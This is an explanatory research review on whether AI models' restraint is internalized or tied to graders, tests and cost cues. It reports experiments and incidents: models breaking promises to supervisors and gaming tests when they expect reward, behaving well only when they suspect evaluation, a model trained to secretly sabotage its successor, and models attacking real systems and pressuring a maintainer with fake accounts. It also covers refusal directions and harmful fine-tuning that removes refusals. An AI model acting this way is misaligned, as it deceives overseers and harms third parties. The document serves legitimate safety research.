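Telling a model that nobody is watching is a poor way to check whether its good behaviour depends on being graded. The model may not believe it, and a model that suspects a test usually believes both that someone will score its answer and that no real person can get hurt. A model with an internalized constraint could reasonably act on the second belief, just as a robot that spares flowers might drive over plastic ones, but the first belief should not affect its behaviour. A good experiment therefore changes what the model believes about its grader while keeping its beliefs about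 the harm the same.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI train two copies of the same model, each on about 9,200 generated documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the automated grader that scores OpenAI's models gives higher scores to one way of writing code, while users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two ways are swapped. Both copies then get the same programming tasks, with no mention of which way scores higher or which way users prefer.

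For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measurement is:

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that sided with users and zero for one that ignored both. Both styles are correct, so the model has little other reason to switch between them.

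The documents describe only what the grader and the users want. If they also described AI systems writing comprehensions, the model might simply imitate those systems.

Changing only one belief would leave the result ambiguous, because a model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials, after they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and switched to comprehensions. In these trials, the model's behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named. Giving two authorities conflicting preferences removes the ambiguity, because the model cannot satisfy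 both.

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflict in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. The models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to think about them, and some took the conflict for a test. In one run, GPT-5.5 submitted the code that users supposedly preferred because it had inferred that it was being tested. Tests using prompts also showed no growth in reward-seeking during o3's training, whereas tests using documents did. The researchers attribute this difference to a failure of the prompts. Their argument is partly circular, since it assumes that reward-seeking grew, but they also found that the size of the gap depended on where in the prompt the conflict appeared.

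### Does the method find the right answer?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users.

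The results were less clear on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which was the least successful of the three, and point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it makes a small gap hard to interpret. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to another are more informative.

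Redwood Research supplied a more independent check with two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests meant to check their code. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

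These figures cover one style choice, between comprehensions and loops, on short Python tasks. The cheating models also favoured the grader more strongly on most of the other tasks, although Kimi's results were mixed on one set.

The researchers ran document training only once for most settings. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the share of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. The five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so that range probably understates the noise, but a gap of 50 points is unlikely to come from noise alone.

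### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained it to be more capable. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on style grew from the first checkpoint to the last, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between the other three authorities changed much less, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of longer programming exercises.

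Because a preference for one style of code harms nobody, the researchers wrote new documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task. To get the necessary rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint did so.

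| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. The same belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which involved pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

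In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure. It then worked out that stopping would make the grader's tests fail, and it made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a tester who saw only the copy that believed the grader was honest would conclude that the late checkpoint kept its promises, and kept them better than the early one. The model did hold back in that condition, but it mostly stopped doing so when its belief about the grader changed.

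None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can produce but not what constraint training produced in o3 or any released model. Researchers could measure the effect of constraint training by running the same test before and after training a model to keep its promises. If the model internalized the constraint, it should keep its promises under both beliefs. If it learned only that graders reward honesty, new documents about the grader should be able to undo much of the improvement.

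### Other explanations for the gap

Both sets of documents discuss honesty and promises at length, which may have primed the model to consider these subjects. This probably happened with the early checkpoint, which broke its promise much less often after reading either set than before. The rates of 40% and 24% are therefore poor estimates of how the model would normally behave. The difference between them is more reliable, since both copies read about honesty and its prominence alone cannot explain why they behaved differently.

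The late checkpoint may also have been better at recalling the documents. On ten of the sets of coding tasks, the researchers looked at the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning. The early checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents in about 1% of these, and the late one in about 11%. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the documents correctly, the grader's influence still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, this check used few answers from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of the ten sets.

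A harder problem is that the model may not have recalled both sides of the conflict in many of the coding answers. In those tests, o3's written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned those of users or the leadership. A model that recalls only what the grader wants no longer faces a conflict, and it may again treat the grader's preference as a clue to what everyone wants. The model that broke its promise in the example above, by contrast, had recalled both sides.

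Models might also recognize the new beliefs as a trick and behave accordingly. Højmark and colleagues used other language models to search about 80,000 answers for signs of this, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one answer that suggested the information might be fake. The search could detect only doubts a model wrote down, and the researchers don't know how many of those it missed. They are unsure whether the method will still work on more capable models.

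The method is also better at finding reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before they got reliable results. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be seeking reward, or the documents might not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its work.

### Training against covert actions

In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They taught the models a constraint by training them to cite and apply written rules against deceptive and covert actions. In out-of-distribution tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. In the rare remaining failures, o3 sometimes acted without considering the rules and sometimes considered them but broke them anyway.

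A fall this large could mean either that the model has lost its tendency to act covertly or that it has become better at hiding covert actions. Penalizing whatever a monitor flags can teach a model to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping it.

Even before this training, o3's honesty sometimes depended on what it believed about the test. In one scenario, o3 had to grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming, knowing that an honest grade would stop its deployment. In some runs, it answered honestly only because it had inferred that its alignment was being tested. In rare cases, it believed the developers' claim that they could not read its reasoning, and gave a false grade.

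Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, became more common after the training. This awareness made o3 less likely to act covertly, so it may explain part of the improvement.

A rough calculation limits how much of the improvement evaluation awareness could explain. After the training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of runs. If it would have acted covertly in all of those runs had it not noticed the test, its rate of covert actions would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still far below the original 13%. The limit is higher for o4-mini, whose covert actions fell from 8.7% to 0.3% while its mentions of evaluation rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Without awareness, its rate could have been as high as 5.8%, so awareness could account for up to two thirds of its improvement.

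That assumption is extreme, but the calculation includes only awareness that the models put into words, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always verbalize its awareness of being evaluated. Awareness can also grow without safety training. When OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning for capability alone, the share of runs that mentioned evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. At that level, we could no longer use the same calculation to rule out that awareness explains the whole of a fall as large as o3's.

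Højmark and colleagues also note that, in the anti-scheming study, the training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that a model which thinks about its grader may learn from safety training only what the grader rewards in that setting. This would limit how well the training carries over, even if the model's behaviour during training looked perfect.

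### A goal that came before the constraint

A constraint may also conflict with a goal the model already has. To study this, Apollo Research first trained o4-mini to secretly pursue the goal of sabotaging "GPT-5", which it described as the model's successor. Afterwards, o4-mini also acted covertly more often in situations unrelated to GPT-5. The researchers then gave it the anti-scheming training.

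The training largely suppressed the sabotage, and the model consistently followed the rules in ordinary testing. When the researchers searched harder for failures, they still found cases where it broke the rules to pursue its old goal. The training had therefore prevented the harmful behaviour in most situations without entirely removing the goal behind it.

This was an easy version of the problem in two respects. The researchers had only recently instilled the goal, and a goal acquired over a long training run might be harder to remove. They also did not try to make the model resist the new training. A model that realized what the training was for could behave well until it was over, and the results in training would look the same.

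### Behaving well only in tests

A model can learn to behave well only in tests, even if it has no beliefs about a grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes reinforcement learning experiments in four environments with deliberate loopholes. One loophole rewarded language models for complying with rules only in certain contexts, and the models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests.

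The delivery robot could learn the same thing. Suppose an inspector stands beside some of the flower beds, and training penalizes the robot for crushed flowers only when the inspector is there. The shortcut earns 10 points and the safe route 8, so the robot scores highest by going around the inspected beds and crossing the rest. The inspector has become a cost cue, just like a marker, and the robot doesn't need to understand what an inspector is for.

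A policy that responds only to signs of a test is avoiding measured cost, but the contrastive belief test could fail to detect this because new documents about what graders want would not affect the policy. A tester would have to vary the signs of a test directly while keeping the harm and the reward the same.

Such shortcuts can be hard to notice. In the experiments, ordinary measures of performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while models learned to exploit the loopholes. The exploits carried over to other tasks to a limited extent, and other models could learn them through supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model that already had. In several cases, the exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them by reinforcement. The researchers built the loopholes themselves, so these results show that models can learn such shortcuts, but not how often this happens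 in commercial training.

### When a model suspects a test almost every time

Suspicion of tests has become much more common since the anti-scheming study. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. With so few runs free of this suspicion, it is hard to compare how the model behaves with and without it.

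The figure does not show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, or that it can tell a test from real use. If it also wondered about tests in 90% of its ordinary work, its suspicions would barely separate the two, and its conduct in tests might be a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere. If it did so in only 5%, it could behave very differently outside tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore examine both how inclined and how able models are to distinguish tests from deployment.

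A good test result is hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its simulated scenarios, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

Reading what models write may also become a less reliable way to measure their awareness of being graded. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

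### Believing that the harm is not real

Suspecting that it was being tested made o3 more honest, but this kind of suspicion can also weaken restraint. A model that decides its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can get hurt.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

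Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. To test the explanation, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

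The model was capable of reading the evidence more accurately. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when the researchers showed them individual pieces of the evidence without the history of the task. Anthropic calls the original reasoning biased because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

A policy that aims to avoid harm should stop before it is certain that the target is real. If it gives the possible damage 100 times as much weight as success in the exercise, it should stop once it estimates more than a 1% chance that the target is real. A model that carries on as this estimate rises, and stops only near 100%, either gives the damage little weight or is not using its own estimate.

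Other models' behaviour depended on different beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

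A separate incident occurred in UK AISI's own tests in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

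The follow-up experiments weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 was simply mistaken about whether the situation was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Zhou and colleagues had already found that computer-use agents could recognize a harm and still fail to avoid it in much more ordinary tasks.

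These incidents show that restraint can fail when a model has a convenient reason to believe that an act is harmless or permitted. They are not clear cases of reward-seeking, because Anthropic found no sign that the models in its own four incidents had goals beyond the assigned exercise, and a model can pursue a task recklessly without thinking about who will grade it.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included.

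The remaining 30% is difficult to judge because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for real situations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. The original incident supports their view, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

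## What do the internals of trained models show?

Two policies can behave identically in training for different reasons, but that difference must exist somewhere in their networks. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, thousands per token in a language model. If a model declines a request because it detects a harm, its activations should represent that harm in some way, and changing that representation should change the response.

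### Information that is present and information that matters

A researcher could look for information about flowers in the delivery robot's activations by recording them at 300 planted patches and 300 bare ones, then training a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of patch apart. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe also classifies new patches correctly, the activations contain information about flowers.

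Researchers often picture a set of activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The difference between two averages then gives a direction in that space:

v = (average activations with flowers) − (average activations without flowers)

The further a patch lies along v, the more its activations resemble those for flowers.

None of this shows that the robot uses the information. Suppose its last layer contains just two numbers, f for flowers and m for a marker, each either 0 or 1. The robot takes the safe route whenever:

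0 × f + 5 × m > 2

A probe would find f with perfect accuracy, even though flowers never affect the route. Real networks can contain such unused information because earlier training required it. For example, a camera network may have learned to name plants, and a language model learns about poison and theft by predicting text.

A causal intervention tests whether the information affects the network's behaviour, usually by changing activations while the network is running. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activations, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Patching copies activations from one run into another. Pruning instead cuts connections. In the two-number robot, changing m switches the route, but changing f from 0 to 1 does not.

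The four dispositions make different predictions about such experiments.

| Disposition | What should cause avoidance | Effect of strengthening the representation of harm where no cost cue is present |
|---|---|---|
| Internalized constraint | The representation of harm | More avoidance |
| Measured-cost avoidance | The representation of the cue | None |
| Reward-seeking | The verdict expected from the grader | More avoidance if the model infers that the grader would penalize the act |
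| Habit tied to the training setting | The representation of the familiar setting, together with harm or a cue | More avoidance in the familiar setting at most |

Reward-seeking is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a model that becomes more convinced an action is harmful may also expect a worse grade for it. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of harm without changing its beliefs about the grader.

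Like policies, probes can learn a cue that accompanies harm instead of the harm itself. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. When the harmless examples came from one set of ordinary text, the probes correctly classified at least 99% of the requests in four harmful collections. After the researchers cleaned the collections to control for patterns of wording, accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. The probes had mainly learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, which appeared together with harm in their training data, as markers appear with flowers in the robot's park.

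### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal in chat models largely to one direction in the models' activations. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. This is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents, which could be the harm in a request, some feature of the wording, or only the decision to decline.

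The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether the content was harmful. A direction that only made the model more likely to produce stock phrases would also raise the refusal score.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, which described families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests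 but also more harmless ones. The researchers explain this by a shared core of features that produces refusal, plus features for each category that shape its style.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied how safety training changes a network's weights. They built an artificial language in which a task and its object together determine whether a request is safe. In English, for example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. They trained small models on this language with three kinds of safety training and ran similar tests on Llama models where they could.

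All three methods changed the weights very little. The changes pushed the activations for unsafe inputs towards the null space of a weight matrix W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0, so that part of the network passed on little of an unsafe input. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, and disguised unsafe inputs were closer to the safe cluster, so the model processed them as if they were safe.

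Such a small change isn't necessarily superficial. In the two-number robot, changing one weight from 0 to 5 would make flowers affect the route as strongly as markers do. A small change can connect refusal to an existing representation of harm or to a cue, and the size of the change doesn't show which.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined what the refusal direction represents. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed text that closes the user's turn. Their key cases were the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because there the model's response does not match the harmfulness of the request.

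In the model's internal representations at the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to fall near other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused tended to fall near other harmless ones. At the end of the full prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse them. So when the model responded wrongly, it had often already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

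The harmless requests that the model refused are evidence against the idea that activations at the end of a request reflect only alarming words. Many of these requests presumably contain such words, since the model refused them. If the activations reflected nothing else, these requests should have fallen among the harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No", so agreeing meant calling the request harmful. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at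 "No".

The change to "Certainly" is convincing, because a direction that merely produced refusals would have made "No" more likely. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence. A reader of a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work more shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal in the context. But if it makes "No" more likely whatever the request, an answer of "No" cannot show that the model still judged the request harmless.

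Some disguised requests reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Jain and colleagues instead argue that disguised requests pass because they resemble safe ones. Both accounts may be right, since the result could depend on the disguise and on where in the prompt researchers look. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reported the same general structure in five model families.

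Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary from one kind of risk to another, while refusal directions are more alike. They suggest that the effects of narrow harmful training may spread to other subjects because the training acts on this shared refusal mechanism, which is an alternative to the persona explanation. The same mechanism might help explain why Del Pinal and colleagues' training against harassment also reduced help with chemical harm. Such training could make refusal easier to trigger without teaching the model anything about chemicals.

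These findings do not fully establish an internalized constraint. Steering along the harmfulness direction caused refusals, which would have to happen if the constraint were internalized. But Zhao and colleagues studied finished chat models and ordinary requests, where most harms come with typical phrases. They also did not test whether the harmfulness direction causes refusals through an expectation about grading.

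### Recognizing a request and complying anyway

A study of code-writing models shows how much a model's refusal of harmful requests can diverge from its recognition of them. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained three safety-trained models on harmful examples. The models' compliance with a set of requests for malicious code rose from 8%, 25% and 31% to 97–98%.

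The researchers also trained probes on each model's activations at the end of the prompt, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about computer security. They evaluated the probes by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

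After the harmful training, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of all three models, and the curves for the original and retrained models nearly coincided. The probes therefore correctly ordered more than 87,000 of the 90,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The retrained models still contained the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but they hardly ever acted on it.

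Zhao and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning barely affected the harmfulness signal. However, Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each version of a model. Their result shows that each version contains information that separates the requests, but that information could have moved to different activations. The probes may also have relied partly on wording, as in *False Sense of Security*. The researchers measured AUC and compliance on different collections of requests, so the models may have recognized fewer of the requests they complied with than the AUC suggests.

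A model can begin by refusing a harmful request and still go on to fulfil it. Tian and colleagues sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely one retrained model was to open with a refusal. In 83 cases, the model opened with a refusal and then produced the harmful content anyway, including 22 of the 32 cases where the probability of an opening refusal was above 90%. A measure that checks only for an apology at the start would count these answers as safe.

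The study's main purpose was to prevent this damage. Its defence keeps a model's first-token probabilities on eight fixed harmful prompts close to the original model's, and trains the model to complete a stock refusal to each prompt. Across five models and three collections of requests, models complied with 95% of requests after harmful training alone and 23% after harmful training with the defence. The defended models fully refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that look harmful.

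Eight prompts and one stock refusal are unlikely to teach a model what malicious code is, so the defence probably works by preserving the link between refusal and a distinction the model already makes. That distinction could be based on harm or on something that usually accompanies it, such as the vocabulary of attacks, but the low rate of mistaken refusals suggests that it depends on more than a few alarming words.

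These models can therefore recognize harm without acting on that recognition. But the experiment shows more about what later training can undo than about what safety training first taught, because enough contrary training can remove restraint whether a model learned to avoid harm or only to avoid measured cost. In either case, a probe could still find information about harm afterwards, since that information may come from pretraining rather than safety training.

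To learn what safety training adds, researchers would need to test the same model before and after it, using requests without familiar phrases. If strengthening the harmfulness signal had no effect on refusal before safety training and a large effect afterwards, training would have connected the two. SInternal's gains from teaching models to judge their own answers might come from such a connection, but nobody has reported testing SInternal this way.

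### Different training, different mechanisms

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer to such a comparison by giving safety training to three models that had none. They used three methods: SFT on safe answers, SFT on reasoning followed by a safe answer, and ORPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

The table shows two behavioural results for each model. The first is the share of harmful requests, including disguised ones, that the model answered harmfully. The second is the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that it refused.

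| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 6% | 72% / 0% | 33% / 17% |
| SFT | 34% / 60% | 31% / 36% | 7% / 62% |
| SFT with reasoning | 7% / 43% | 8% / 1% | 4% / 24% |
| ORPO | 1% / 34% | 0% / 32% | 4% / 32% |

Plain SFT looks most like cue avoidance. After it, Llama and Gemma still answered about a third of the harmful requests, yet all three models refused many harmless ones. Adding reasoning to the training reduced both kinds of error in every model, especially Gemma. But on a separate set of disguised requests, the models trained with reasoning still gave harmful answers to 37–45%, compared with 3–22% for those trained with ORPO.

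Nguyen and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each version of the models from the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose only gradually through the network after training with reasoning. This may be because a model trained to reason makes part of its decision while writing, so less of the decision is visible as it reads the prompt.

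Patching showed that the most influential components also changed. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After training with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In Gemma, similar effects were spread over many components after SFT and ORPO, but the pattern was uneven after training with reasoning.

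In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal in the layers where the direction was strongest reduced harmful answers by 18.8 points, compared with only 5.8 points for steering in the layers with the largest causal effects. Following earlier work, Nguyen and colleagues call the first group recognition layers and the second execution layers. If the labels are right, this suggests that strengthening recognition reduces harmful answers more than strengthening the response itself. But the researchers chose the recognition layers by the size of the difference between prompts, and any difference between the prompts, including wording, could contribute to that size.

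Steering can also damage a model in ways that look like a change of disposition, because a model that can no longer answer anything also stops giving harmful answers. In Llama after plain SFT, moderate steering reduced accuracy on general test questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the steering strength reduced it to zero. In Gemma, accuracy hardly changed, so the steering results there are easier to trust.

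Plain SFT and SFT with reasoning can be compared fairly cleanly because both used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and its results may reflect the data as well as the method. The measurements were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice, its responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

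The study suggests that the training method affects how a model refuses, even when the intended behaviour is the same. It cannot show which method comes closest to an internalized constraint, because the harmful prompts in the 256 pairs differed from the harmless ones in both harm and wording, and none of the interventions changed one without the other.

### A robot that detected people and treated them like objects

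In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied OmniVLA, a robot navigation model with 7 billion parameters that learned by imitating recorded journeys. They varied a hazard and a visual cue separately. They used image editing to replace pedestrians with objects such as bins and traffic cones in the same positions, and they also made the same pedestrian more or less conspicuous against the background.

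OmniVLA made wider detours round more conspicuous pedestrians. It did not systematically distinguish people from objects, and its average clearance for the two differed by only 2 millimetres. Visual contrast served as a cue to keep away, much like a marker on a flower bed.

Probes inside the model could nevertheless distinguish people from objects, most easily in the middle layers, and predict an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy. The collision signal was equally strong in every layer, including the last, which feeds the part of the network that chooses movements, but the robot took no preventive action.

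Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had the information but did not use it. Their image tests support this for the difference between people and objects, since changing one into the other hardly affected the route. The evidence is weaker for collisions, because a signal that is wrong a quarter of the time may be too unreliable to act on. They also did not test whether changing the signals inside the original model would change its movements.

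They then trained the model to use the information. In one stage, they added a connection from the middle layers to the part that chooses movements, and the model learned from matched images to leave more room for people. In another, it learned to slow down or stop in situations that had led to near-collisions. Of 4,902 video frames, the number with a predicted near-collision fell from 2,460 to 334. The model gave people more room than matched objects in 93% of comparisons, up from 53%, but the average difference in clearance was only 4.5 centimetres.

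The two training stages had separate effects. Training on people and objects alone taught the robot to treat people differently from objects, raising the comparison score to 96%, but slightly increased near-collisions. Training on collisions alone cut near-collisions by 58% but left the comparison score at 36%.

OmniVLA learned by imitation, without a measured cost, so its internals show what a policy may contain before anyone constrains it. Training with a cost for collisions could connect the collision signal to the robot's movements, or it could strengthen the robot's response to contrast. Either change would reduce collisions with conspicuous people.

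### Verified policies and learned cost signals

Gross and Spieker (2025) studied much smaller networks in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. One network controlled a simulated taxi that had to deliver passengers before it ran out of fuel. They used a model checker, which calculates exact probabilities from a formal description of the environment, to confirm that the taxi always completed two jobs. They then mapped which units in the network tended to be active together and ranked each unit by how strongly it was connected to other important units.

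The ranking is based on correlations, so the researchers checked it by pruning connections from the inputs. Cutting those from the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs reduced the probability of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25. For the first job alone, the important inputs included the fuel level, and cutting the connections from the top-ranked inputs reduced the probability of finishing it to zero.

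These are causal results, but the "safety" properties were mostly about finishing jobs, and training had no separate cost constraint. A taxi that cannot tell where its passenger wants to go will fail to finish its job. The method could reveal more about the delivery robot. A model checker could confirm that the robot avoids every planted bed, and researchers could then cut the marker input and check again. If the robot began to cross planted beds, that would show that its perfect record had depended on the markers.

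Some constrained policies have an explicit representation of danger because their designers added one. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps remain before a policy reaches an unsafe state, and gave the prediction to the policy as an extra input. In the simulated tasks, this input made learning safer and more efficient, and the predictions also helped on a new task.

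In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, an ordinary agent penalized for entering the water came to give all squares similarly low values, and often moved back and forth near its starting point. It could avoid the penalty without learning where the danger was. When Mani and colleagues told the agent how far each square was from the water, it learned to distinguish risky squares from safe ones and reached its goal.

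However, the learned version defines an unsafe state by the cost signal or by the early end of an episode. Suppose the delivery robot will cross an unmarked bed in 3 steps and a marked one in 7. If only the marked bed has a cost, the correct training label is 7 steps. The network would learn to predict measured cost, and the policy would get no warning before it crushed the flowers in the unmarked bed.

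None of these robot and game studies separates a hazard from its cost cue inside a constrained policy. A researcher could use the four-cell test to do this. After training the robot with marked beds only, they could compare its activations for unmarked beds and unmarked gravel to find a direction for flowers, and for marked and unmarked gravel to find a direction for markers. Adding each direction separately as the robot approaches unmarked gravel would show which one makes it turn aside. The flower direction would also provide an estimate of how many unmarked beds the robot recognizes, which the correction for missed harms requires.

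Brown and Young's maze agents would be a convenient place to start, because their objects already vary independently in colour and shape. A researcher could make one shape harmful, attach a penalty to it, and always give it the same colour in training. The networks start with random parameters, so any representation of the harmful shape would have to come from this training rather than from earlier text or images.
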